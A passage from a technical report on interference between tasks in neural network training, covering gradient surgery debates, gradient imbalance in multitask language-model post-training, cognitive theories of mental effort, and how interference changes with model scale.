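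Gradients alone do not show whether two tasks interfere because the model lacks capacity or because the tasks contradict each other. Once joint training has settled on a compromise, the weighted gradients cancel out (w_A g_A + w_B g_B = 0). Unless both gradients are zero, their cosine is −1 in either case.

### The dispute over surgery

Two studies in 2022 challenged the gains reported for PCGrad and similar methods. One, by Kurin and colleagues, compared them with the simplest alternative, adding up the losses with equal weights. They trained this baseline with standard single-task techniques, such as weight decay and, for the robot tasks, a larger store of past experience and better scaling of the rewards. No specialized method consistently beat it on three image datasets or on the robot tasks. On the set of 50 robot tasks, a baseline run took about 15 hours, while a PCGrad run took more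 than a week.

One of the image datasets contains photographs of faces, each with 40 attributes to predict. Without weight decay or similar aids, plain training quickly brought the training loss on every attribute close to its minimum. Kurin and colleagues infer that the main difficulty was overfitting, meaning the network fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. If so, most of what looked like interference in this dataset came from overfitting rather than from any of the three causes.

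Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, using a small model of 120 million parameters to make interference worse. They varied French's share of the training data from 10 to 90 per cent and tried six learning rates for each share, training 54 models to trace the curve of best available tradeoffs between the two languages. PCGrad and the other specialized methods all landed on this curve. In most runs, the task weights implied by these methods hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

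Earlier studies may have found gains from methods such as PCGrad because they tuned their baselines poorly. Published error rates for PCGrad on the face dataset range from 8.69 to 10.01 per cent. Xin and colleagues measured 9.35 per cent for PCGrad and 9.23 per cent for tuned fixed weights. In their translation experiments, the choice of three learning rates to try affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did.

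These results suggest that gradient surgery mostly selects a point on the tradeoff curve without moving the curve. In theory, too, PCGrad with two tasks stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed. This is true all along a smooth tradeoff curve, so the method stops at the first point it reaches. Surgery could still help a network that has not reached the curve, but in these experiments careful tuning worked equally well. A larger network did move the curve. With 187 million parameters, Xin and colleagues got lower losses on both languages.

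Hu and colleagues later showed that when capacity is scarce, some points on the Pareto front may be out of reach for every choice of fixed weights. In their example with three tasks and one shared unit, these points include the solution that treats the tasks most evenly. In an experiment on real data, specialized methods found balanced solutions that fixed weights missed. Such methods can widen the choice of compromises, but by definition no method can get beyond the front.

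### Large gradients in language models

Conflict seems to be less common in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients in large-scale language-model training are usually aligned or nearly perpendicular. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds less interference in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. But in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) observed that particular skills can still deteriorate when the whole model's gradients are nearly perpendicular.

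One task can dominate training even when the tasks don't conflict. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One training mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions. Another combined simple arithmetic with two sets of harder mathematics problems. Each training example was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture.

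In the first mixture, the squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the second, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long. All tasks share one learning rate. If that rate is low enough to keep training stable on arithmetic, the model may learn the other tasks too slowly.

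The large gradients did not bring correspondingly large improvements. Programming was among the tasks whose reward rose least, and arithmetic improved least of the three in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger. Average accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and mixture, although it should have risen if large gradients marked the tasks with most to gain. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 62.0 to 60.5 per cent on the first mixture and from 69.7 to 66.0 on the second. To save computation, the researchers measured gradients only in the model's last attention block, one of the parts that combine information from different words.

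One task can have a larger gradient than another without having more room for improvement. Suppose a task's loss is ½a(x − x*)², where x* is the best value of a parameter x and a is the curvature. The squared gradient is then 2a times the loss that training can still remove. Within one task, a larger gradient means there is more left to learn. But if two tasks have the same amount left to learn and one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues derive a more general version of this relation, and could not explain the imbalance in gradient size by the tasks' rewards or the lengths of prompts and answers.

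In the earlier example, a worker who is paid the same rate for two equally demanding tasks puts equal effort into both. In training, by contrast, each task contributes to a step in proportion to its weight times the length of its gradient, wᵢ|gᵢ|. With equal weights, arithmetic can contribute 5.7 times as much as harder mathematics, even when arithmetic has less room to improve. Learning can therefore be divided according to gradient size instead of reward weight, even between tasks that a developer values and rewards equally.

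For a developer, Holmström's advice to pay less for competing work would then mean lowering the weight of tasks with large gradients, even if they are no less valuable. Wu and colleagues did not test whether equalizing the gradients improves results. If a network has enough capacity, one task's gradient dominating the others should mainly affect how quickly each task improves, since training with any positive weights eventually leads to the same point. But the gradient of an unrewarded quality is not part of the sum, so even a large one does not protect that quality from harm.

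### Surgery inside a language model

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, revisited PCGrad for reinforcement learning on language models. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics and general chat. The reward for mathematics was based on correct answers, and the reward for chat came from another model trained to judge responses. The two tasks' gradients often conflicted, much more in some parts of the network than in others.

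A single dot product for the whole model can hide conflict between two tasks' gradients. If the dot product is +0.5 in one part of the network and −0.5 in another, the total is zero and PCGrad does nothing. If the total is negative, PCGrad also alters parts that had no conflict. Modular gradient surgery applies the same projection separately within each module, such as the attention block of one layer. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and logic outside the training domains.

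| Model | Training domains | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat, following instructions | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, chat, following instructions | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, nearly all of the improvement comes from surgery itself, and applying it by module adds only 0.7 and 0.1 points. About 3 points of Qwen's 4.5-point gain come from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Xin and colleagues' objection also still applies, because Cai and colleagues tried only three ratios of mathematics to chat for plain mixing (1:9, 1:1 and 9:1), and only on Qwen. Better-tuned weights might have done as well.

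The Qwen results are more informative about capacity. A model trained only on mathematics averaged 61.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, and one trained only on chat averaged 47.9 on the chat benchmarks. Plain mixing of the two gave 58.9 and 38.0, while modular surgery gave 60.0 and 50.6 in a network of the same size. Qwen therefore had room for both skills at close to specialist level, and the ten-point drop in chat under plain mixing came from how it was trained. Adding instruction-following to the plain mixture also raised the chat average to 49.3. If capacity had been the limit, a third task should have made the drop worse.

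## Does human effort cost itself come from limited shared capacity?

So far, this report has treated effort cost as something that workers have and models lack. Some cognitive scientists think that the cost of mental effort itself comes from limited shared capacity. If so, workers and trained networks have more in common than the economic theory suggests.

### Effort as an opportunity cost

Planning a route, doing mental arithmetic and suppressing a habit all depend on cognitive control, the processes that direct thought and action towards a goal. People can apply these processes to only one or a few tasks at a time. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) proposes that this limit explains why mental work feels unpleasant. Using the processes for one task means not using them for another, so each task has an opportunity cost. In this theory,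 the feeling of effort is the conscious result of weighing a task's benefits against that cost.

The theory also explains fatigue without assuming that a mental resource runs out. As *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* summarizes it, the expected benefit of concentrating on a task falls the longer a person has been doing it. The cost of continuing therefore grows relative to the benefit, and the person feels this as fatigue.

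Effort in this sense is closer to the shadow price of a network's capacity than to the effort cost in contract theory, because it depends on there being something else to do.

In a commentary accompanying the article, Braver (2013) argued that researchers should measure the cost of mental effort as they measure the costs of risk and delay, and that some of the theory's predictions may otherwise be untestable. One such measure is the extra pay people demand for a harder task. *Wagers for work* reports that people generally resist tasks more when the tasks rely heavily on working memory and control. This confirms that mental effort acts as a cost, but not that the cost comes from lost opportunities.

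### Effort as spent energy

An older view is that effort uses up energy, and this has long been mixed together with the idea of limited capacity. *Is Attention Really Effort?* points out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an influential 1973 book, used "exert effort" and "invest capacity" as synonyms and also thought of attention as a kind of energy.

Physical work clearly takes energy, but the energy demand of mental work is disputed. *Rest to Promote Learning* reports that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during a task than at rest. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes evidence that blood glucose stays stable while people do mental tasks, but that in animals such tasks deplete glucose in particular brain regions. A local shortage could therefore occur even when the brain's total energy use changes little.

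*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines explanations based on energy, lost opportunities and a limited number of processing units. It adds that these units gradually weaken with use, which does not happen to a trained model's parameters.

Kurzban and Myers assume that control can serve only a few tasks at once. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, asked why. They doubted that the size of the prefrontal cortex, on which control relies, sets the limit, because it has about three billion neurons. They also doubted that a shortage of energy explains it, since vision uses large areas of the cortex intensely and for long periods.

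### Why tasks collide

In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues illustrate their answer with a 1975 experiment. With some practice, people could type text they saw while repeating aloud words they heard. Even after long practice, they could hardly read text aloud while typing words they heard. Both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands, but in the second, both tasks need the brain's representations of sound and spelling, each of which can represent only one word at a time.

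The bottleneck would then be in the representations that tasks share, and control would be a response to it. Musslick and colleagues compare control to a traffic controller who uses red lights because the roads cross, not because there are too few green lights. Overpasses would let all the traffic move at once, but they take longer to build and cost more.

### A simulation of colliding tasks

Feng and colleagues simulated networks that had N tasks to perform at the same time. Each task has two input units and two output units, and the network performs it correctly when the outputs match the inputs. The left input is always 0.5 and the right is always −0.5. Each input connects to the output on its own side with a weight of 0.5 and to the other output with a weight of −0.5. The left output therefore receives 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.5, which matches the left input.

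Each task's inputs also feed into the outputs of F other tasks, chosen at random. These extra connections represent mappings that are useful on other occasions. Three quarters of them push the output the wrong way. A single wrong-way signal adds −0.5 to the left output and cancels the correct answer, and two reverse it. (The model also rescales the weights to keep the outputs within bounds.)

Every task has a control signal between 0 and 1, which multiplies the activity of its inputs and outputs. All the signals can be at full strength at once, with no penalty for using them. An optimizer searches for the signal settings that minimize the average squared difference between outputs and inputs. Switching a task off stops it from interfering with the others, but the undone task counts as an error. Feng and colleagues counted a task as active if its signal was at least 0.5.

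Without extra connections, the best policy is to run every task. In the table, each task feeds into 20 per cent of the others. The last column gives a rough estimate of the largest set of tasks in which none feeds into another.

| Tasks in the network | Extra connections per task | Active tasks under the best policy | Largest set without crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 | about 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 | about 13 |
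| 1,000 | 200 | 20 or 23 (the article gives both) | about 21 |

A network a hundred times as large can run only about three times as many tasks. This follows from the calculation behind the last column. With 20 per cent overlap, the chance that neither of two tasks feeds into the other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A set of K tasks contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that it has no crossings is 0.64 raised to that power. That chance is about 1 per cent for five tasks and two in a billion for ten. A larger network contains more possible sets, but the largest set without crossings grows only with the logarithm of N.

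The result depends on overlap being a fixed share of the network. If each task fed into just two others regardless of network size, the number of tasks that could run together would grow roughly in proportion to N. *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* similarly distinguishes the maximum possible number of parallel tasks, which grows in proportion to network size, from the number expected under realistic conditions, which grows more slowly.

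Feng and colleagues chose 20 per cent because studies of connections between areas of the macaque brain give estimates of 15 and 23 per cent. Those estimates support the choice only loosely, since brain areas are not tasks. The share of wrong-way connections is a plausible guess. When all the connections push the wrong way, the limit is around 10 tasks at any network size. In a second version, where each task accumulates evidence before responding and the optimizer maximizes reward per unit of time, fewer than 14 of 1,000 tasks can run together.

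People can usually manage only one or two demanding tasks at once. Jonathan Cohen, one of Feng's co-authors, estimates in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads* that other assumptions could bring the model's limit down that far. The simulation explains how a huge brain could have a small limit, but not why the limit should be so close to one.

### Why a brain would share representations

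Sharing representations between tasks speeds up learning. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), describe a network that can name the colour of a word and read the word aloud. It then has to learn a third task, responding to the word by hand, which it learns sooner if it reuses its existing representation of words. But activating that representation also starts the reading task, which interferes with naming the colour. The network therefore can't name colours and respond to words by hand at the same time, even though these two tasks have no representation in common. A separate representation of words for the manual task would avoid this interference but take longer to learn.

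*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) tested this by varying how many hidden units the tasks shared. More sharing made learning faster but worsened performance when the tasks were done at the same time. Some interference remained even when the tasks shared no hidden units, so shared units were not its only source.

*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice between shared and separate representations as an optimization problem whose solution depends on what the environment demands. Musslick and colleagues add that sharing is better when a person needs a new skill soon, whereas separate representations can be worth the extra training if the person will use the skill for years. They cite brain imaging in which people whose representations of two tasks separated more with practice also improved more at doing both together.

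### From collisions to effort cost

Feng and colleagues suggest that the unpleasantness of mental effort may be a built-in bias against using control too widely, which reduces the risk of interference between tasks. Musslick and colleagues connect this to the opportunity-cost theory. Shared representations force people to do demanding tasks one at a time, so doing one means giving up the others. Effort cost would then be partly a signal of interference. The simulation doesn't test this last idea because it includes no penalty for using control.

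If a worker's tasks compete because they rely on shared representations, then workers and models are more alike than they seem, since artificial networks also have shared representations.

Limited shared capacity may not fully explain effort cost, because people also avoid concentrating hard on a single task when no other task interferes with it. Musslick and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of switching tasks. Strong concentration leaves activity that persists and disrupts the next task, and in their simulations weaker control earned more reward when tasks changed often. This mechanism is separate from shared capacity, and it has no clear counterpart in a language model that begins each conversation with no activity left over from the last.

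Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject theories that explain the feeling of effort by cost. Suppose reading a difficult book is worth 10 to someone and watching television is worth 5. If the book becomes gripping and its value rises to 15, reading stops feeling effortful, although television is as attractive as before. The feeling therefore seems to depend on relative cost. But someone cycling up a steep hill to a party still feels the effort if the party's value jumps from 10 to 1,000, which suggests that the feeling depends on absolute cost. Holton and Holton also argue that many costs don't feel like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's rebuke, but watching takes no effort. In their view, effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as fatigue, pain or boredom.

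The hill example is a problem for any theory that covers both physical and mental effort, but less so for one limited to mental work. A defender of the opportunity-cost theory could also reply that watching television uses little cognitive control, so it keeps few scarce processes from other uses. The contract theory doesn't have to explain the feeling of effort, because it assumes only that the worker acts as if effort were costly. But if Holton and Holton are right, the feeling is not evidence of interference, and we lose one reason for comparing workers to networks.

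Researchers also disagree about what limits multitasking. People respond more slowly to a task that closely follows another, and many psychologists attribute this delay to a central bottleneck, a single mechanism that handles one task at a time. Musslick and Cohen reply that practicing both tasks together can reduce or eliminate the delay. Defenders of the bottleneck answer that practice merges the two tasks into one. *Is multitasking efficient?*, published in 2026, still discusses a central bottleneck, divided resources and conflict between tasks as sources of multitasking costs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026) find no agreed definition of effort and no single reliable marker of it. Interference is therefore a serious candidate explanation for part of the cost of mental effort, but it has not been established.

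### Limits on performing and limits on learning

Even if interference explains the human limit, that limit is on performing tasks at the same time, usually tasks the person has already learned, whereas the limit in model training is on what training can store in the parameters. Musslick and Cohen distinguish multitasking from "multitask learning", in which a network trains on several related tasks.

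The overlap that makes tasks interfere when people do them at the same time can also speed up learning. People's difficulty in doing two things at once is therefore not evidence that training a model on one skill harms another. Whether it does depends on whether the tasks' gradients conflict.

The remedies for interference differ too. A person can avoid it by finishing one task before starting the next, and normally keeps both skills. Training a model on one task at a time doesn't protect it, because each update for one task can still worsen its performance on the other.

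Copying a model removes the human limit on performing but not the limit on learning. A worker who spends an hour on measured work can't spend that hour on anything else. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model, each with the whole network to itself, and the copies compete only for computing power, which the developer can buy. But all the copies have the same parameters, so if training has displaced a quality from the model, every copy lacks it.

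The human case is a better guide to what happens within a single answer, which may need to be correct, clear and tactful at once. Running extra copies of the network doesn't help there, because one network has to produce all three qualities together. Musslick and colleagues note that machine learning has paid little attention to whether networks can perform several tasks simultaneously. Their theory suggests that if the optimizer in Feng and colleagues' simulation were rewarded for only some of the tasks, it would switch off any others that interfered with them but would gain nothing by switching off the rest.

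## Does interference between tasks shrink as models grow?

If tasks compete because a network lacks capacity, a larger network should lose less performance from training on several at once. To test this, researchers train models of several sizes, some on one task alone and others on a mixture that includes it, and compare their results on that task. Many of these experiments use languages as the tasks, because researchers can add them one at a time and know exactly what share of the data is in each.

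### Translation models of four sizes

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained networks to translate between English and up to 15 other languages. For a given direction, such as English to Spanish, they compared a bilingual model, trained only on that direction, with a multilingual model of the same size. Their measure of interference is

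I = (L_bi − L_multi) / L_bi,

where L_bi and L_multi are the two models' losses on test sentences in that direction. If the bilingual loss is 2.0 and the multilingual loss is 2.1, I is −0.05, so the other languages have raised the loss by 5 per cent. A positive value means synergy.

The four model sizes had 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to and from numbers. All four had the same number of layers, and each was twice as wide as the one before.

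In one case, Spanish had about 15 million sentence pairs and made up 20 per cent of the training data. Interference was severe at 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million parameters, the other languages clearly helped Spanish.

These sizes matter only relative to the amount of data. When Shaham and colleagues cut the Spanish data to a quarter, the 44-million-parameter model behaved much as the 176-million-parameter model had with the full set, changing from synergy to interference at the same mixture. Both cases have about 12 parameters per Spanish sentence pair. A model large enough for one dataset can therefore be too small for a bigger one. Interference also depends on the direction of translation. For translation into English, only the smallest model showed interference, and only when the total data far exceeded its capacity.

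Every model trained for up to 100,000 steps with the same amount of data per step, so a multilingual model with a 20 per cent share of Spanish trained on about a fifth as much Spanish as a bilingual model. Some of the interference in small models may therefore come from too little training rather than too little capacity. The results also show only the net effect of adding other languages. Every sentence pair contains English, so data for other languages can teach the model something useful for Spanish, and a positive I shows only that such benefits outweigh the harm.

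### Data share and sampling temperature

Apart from model size and the amount of data, interference depended mainly on a language's share of the examples in each training step. In the two smaller models, adding other languages reduced Spanish's share and made interference worse. The larger models could benefit from a small share. With 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as much data in other languages, Spanish's share was only 3 per cent, but the largest model's loss on Spanish was over 10 per cent lower than the bilingual model's. The similarity and number of languages had much less effect, except when the language of interest had very little data.

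Developers can change the shares without collecting new data. If a language makes up a fraction q of the data, they can sample it in proportion to q^(1/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If two languages make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data, T = 1 keeps those shares, T = 2 gives 75 and 25 per cent, and T = 5 gives 61 and 39 per cent. Raising T has much the same effect as giving the rarer language a larger weight in the loss.

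The table shows how this choice affected Czech, with 52 million sentence pairs, and Turkish, with 0.2 million. The numbers are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Czech comes first in each cell.

| Parameters | Bilingual models | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 19.6 / 7.7 | 16.7 / 4.9 | 15.5 / 9.1 | 14.5 / 10.8 |
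| 44 million | 22.1 / 7.2 | 20.3 / 7.6 | 19.9 / 12.1 | 18.5 / 13.8 |
| 176 million | 23.1 / 5.9 | 22.4 / 10.7 | 22.1 / 14.1 | 21.1 / 13.8 |
| 704 million | 22.9 / 5.4 | 23.4 / 12.5 | 23.0 / 14.2 | 21.9 / 13.9 |

In the two smaller models, each increase in T improves Turkish at the expense of Czech. In the two larger models, raising T from 2 to 5 makes both languages worse. Many earlier studies used T = 5, and Shaham and colleagues suggest that this setting caused some of the severe interference those studies reported. Their suggestion fits Xin and colleagues' finding that well-tuned fixed weights match specialized methods.

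Czech is the cleaner test of the effect of size. At T = 1, the multilingual model scores 2.9 points below the bilingual one at the smallest size, then 1.8 and 0.7 below as size increases, and 0.5 above at the largest. The gains in Turkish are much bigger, but part of that apparent synergy arises because the bilingual Turkish models get worse as they grow, probably from overfitting a small dataset.

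### Speech and the competition barrier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found a similar reversal in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which is trained to transcribe speech in many languages and translate it into English. They compared these joint models with models trained only to transcribe English, at sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. English transcription takes up only 65 per cent of the joint models' training computation, so the researchers adjusted for the computation each model had spent on it. This removes the difference in the amount of training that complicates the translation results. Even after the adjustment, small joint models did worse on English than English-only models, while the largest did better. The largest joint models were slightly ahead even without the adjustment.

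Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried to predict where such reversals happen. They trained models on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules, and on pairs of these. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, half from each of two kinds, they fitted

L_joint = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

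L₁ and L₂ are the losses of models of the same size trained on each kind alone. C is the most that the two kinds can help each other, and the last two terms are the loss added by competition for parameters and for training. Joint training is better when C is greater than the sum of those two terms. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals that sum the competition barrier.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with a model of 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. This prediction was based on models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. Both numbers were slightly above the predicted ones, so the result supports the prediction but doesn't locate the barrier exactly.

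The barrier for speech and text is at about 160 times the size at which interference with Spanish disappeared, so no single model size is large enough for all tasks. The formula also partly assumes that interference shrinks with scale, because with positive exponents, the two competition terms approach zero as N and D grow. Any pair of tasks with a positive C must therefore eventually help each other. The successful prediction for speech and text supports that assumption for one pair of tasks.

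Competition also showed up during training. In one run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, performance on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps while average performance over both kinds of data kept improving. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

### Did size help, or extra data?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, object that earlier studies of mixed data did not isolate the effect of the mixture. Some examples in mixed data are paired, such as a photograph with a question about it, while others are unpaired and contain only a photograph or only text. When researchers added unpaired text to paired data, they changed the mixture but also increased the total amount of data.

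Ma and Narayanan kept the amount of each kind of data fixed and varied how much of it was paired. One of their tasks was to add a digit shown in an image to a digit spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. Neither digit alone gives any clue to the answer. Unpaired examples never helped with this task, and performance stayed at chance until the data contained enough pairs. The benefit of combining two kinds of data therefore depends on how they are combined, which the single constant C cannot capture. An adapted version of Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula had an average error of 10.4 per cent when predicting results for fully paired data from less paired data, compared with 3.2 per cent for the best of Ma and Narayanan's own formulas.

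The same concern applies to the translation experiments, where adding languages increased the total data. The gain of over 10 per cent on Spanish may come largely from the extra examples. The comparison between model sizes is more reliable, because models of all four sizes trained on the same mixtures. Larger models either suffered less harm or benefited more from the extra data, and I cannot separate these effects. Ma and Narayanan held model size fixed when fitting their formula, so their results do not settle this either.

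### The price of an extra language

The largest study of this kind attaches numbers to the trade between tasks and parameters. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs of language models. One set used mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They describe the loss on any one language as

L(K, N, D) = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

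where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from limited capacity, and the third is the loss from limited data.

The fitted exponents are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16 per cent, because the added languages use up capacity. It multiplies the data term by 4^−0.04, a decrease of about 5 per cent, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others, so it needs less data from each.

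A developer can multiply the number of languages by r without raising the loss on any of them by keeping each term of the loss constant. This requires multiplying the model's size by r^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by r^(ψ/β). For four times as many languages, the model must be 1.4 times as large, but each language needs 32 per cent fewer tokens, so total tokens rise by a factor of 2.74 instead of 4. Training computation is proportional to model size times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

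If every language needed its own parameters, the model would have to be four times as large. The much smaller factor of 1.4 suggests that languages share most of what they need. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) likewise explains that correlated tasks can coexist because they can reuse the same stored information, while weakly related tasks have to compete for capacity.

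The formula also implies a reversal like the one in the translation models. Compared with training on one language, training on K languages adds A(K^φ − 1)/N^α to the loss and removes B(1 − K^ψ)/D^β. Only the increase depends on model size. If the data per language stays fixed, the increase shrinks as the model grows, until it is smaller than the reduction and the extra languages lower the loss. More data per language makes the reduction smaller, so the reversal happens at a larger model size, which matches what Shaham and colleagues observed. The published figures imply an α of about 0.45, so doubling the model's size removes only a little over a quarter of the increase, which never reaches zero.

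### Instruction tuning

The studies so far measured performance on tasks in the training mixture, while *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) measured it on tasks left out of training. The model, FLAN, was trained by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on tasks that each come with a written instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence.

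"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested the effect of size by tuning models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. It then compared each model before and after tuning on other types of task, such as answering factual questions. Tuning made the three smaller models worse at these tasks and the two larger ones substantially better.

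Wei and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that learning 40 tasks may fill a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left over and also learns to follow instructions in general. A later result counts against this. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes tuning five sizes of another model, T5, on up to 1,836 tasks. Performance on tasks left out of the tuning generally rose as the number of tasks increased. It peaked early only in the smallest T5. The second smallest, which has far fewer than 8 billion parameters, was still improving with more than 1,800 tasks.

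If 40 tasks could fill a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should have more than filled a much smaller one. The second study therefore makes full capacity a less likely reason for the reversal. It doesn't overturn the reversal, because the two studies used different models and training data, and the second varied the number of tasks instead of comparing tuned models with untuned ones. Another possible explanation is that a small model tuned on only a few dozen tasks learns those tasks without learning to follow instructions, while the updates damage what it knew before.

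### Why larger models keep rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigates the mechanism behind the effect of size by analysing a linear network in which many tasks share one layer. Each task needs several features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency in the data times the feature's importance to the task. A layer with N units does best by representing the N features with the highest utility, so a narrow layer leaves out features that belong to rare tasks, or to complex tasks, where importance is spread over many features.

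Suppose the features of the common tasks have utilities of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A rare task appears in 0.25 per cent of the data and needs one feature of importance 1, so that feature's utility is 1/400. The network keeps the feature if the layer has at least 20 units, because the twentieth common feature has the same utility, 1/20². If the task becomes four times rarer, the layer needs 40 units.

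A second difficulty arises during training because the examples of a rare task are far apart. The network learns a little from each example, but updates for the common tasks can erase it before the next one. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining loss. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become small and erase little of what it learned about the rare task. A narrow network always has some loss left on the common tasks, so their gradients keep changing the shared parameters.

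The researchers tested this by repeatedly withholding a rare task, in one case for 1,280 steps at a time, and then briefly bringing it back. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each return but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it. All the networks could have learned the rare task if trained on it alone, so the narrow ones failed because of competition from the other tasks.

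They then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks whose frequency they controlled. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and the gradients of different tasks interfered less in these models. This fits the translation results and goes further by measuring the interference itself as well as its effect on performance.

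### Where interference remains

Joint training still harms some larger models. Longpre and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model needs to reach a given loss when it trains on one language alone, and when it trains half on that language and half on another. They gave a pair of languages a score of 0 if the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens in total, which means the second language neither helped nor harmed. At 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. A score of −0.39 means the bilingual model needed about 20 per cent more tokens than in the neutral case. They estimated most of these scores from other measurements instead of training a model on every pair.

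That is a stricter test than comparing final losses, because late in training the loss falls so slowly that even a small gap takes many tokens to close. The trend is still the same, with the scores of interfering pairs moving closer to zero as the models grew.

An older result shows that a model with many parameters can still do worse than small ones. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, compared small models, each trained on one language, with a model of 827 million parameters trained on 100 languages. The small models were better at recognizing names in text in four of six languages, including Hindi and Telugu, which have little training text. They also found that gradients from different languages conflicted. But the large model may still have been small for the task of covering 100 languages.

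The clearest disagreement from 2026 comes from models that predict what happens next in a video game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that a single model for 26 Atari games had a consistently higher loss than separate models for each game. The games follow unrelated rules, so one would expect little sharing, and the separate models together have far more parameters than the joint one. Joint training did have one benefit, which was that enlarging the joint model did not make it overfit, while enlarging a single-game model eventually could. The result shows that negative transfer can persist across a range of sizes, but the models tested were smaller than large language models.

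Tasks could also compete for capacity in a very large model if they share a small adapter. Developers often fine-tune large models this way, training only the adapter's added parameters and leaving the rest fixed. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* treats the adapter as the channel with limited capacity, and concludes that weakly related tasks need a larger adapter or separate ones.

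### Tasks that are not in the loss

All these experiments except FLAN measure tasks that the training loss includes, whereas multitask distortion concerns a quality that the loss omits. When a task is in the loss, extra parameters make it easier for the task's own gradient to repair any harm. A larger model may also do less damage to a quality outside the loss, because its features overlap less, but training does nothing to repair the damage that does occur.

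In Huang and colleagues' theory, a task that never appears in the data has no utility, so the network cannot learn it at any width.

The experiment with the withheld task is closer to the case of a quality the model already has, since wide networks retained what they had learned about the task after long periods without training on it. But the task always returned, and the wide networks had nearly mastered the common tasks, so the gradients that could have erased that learning were weak. A developer who introduces a new reward starts with a task the model has not mastered, so the early updates may be much stronger.

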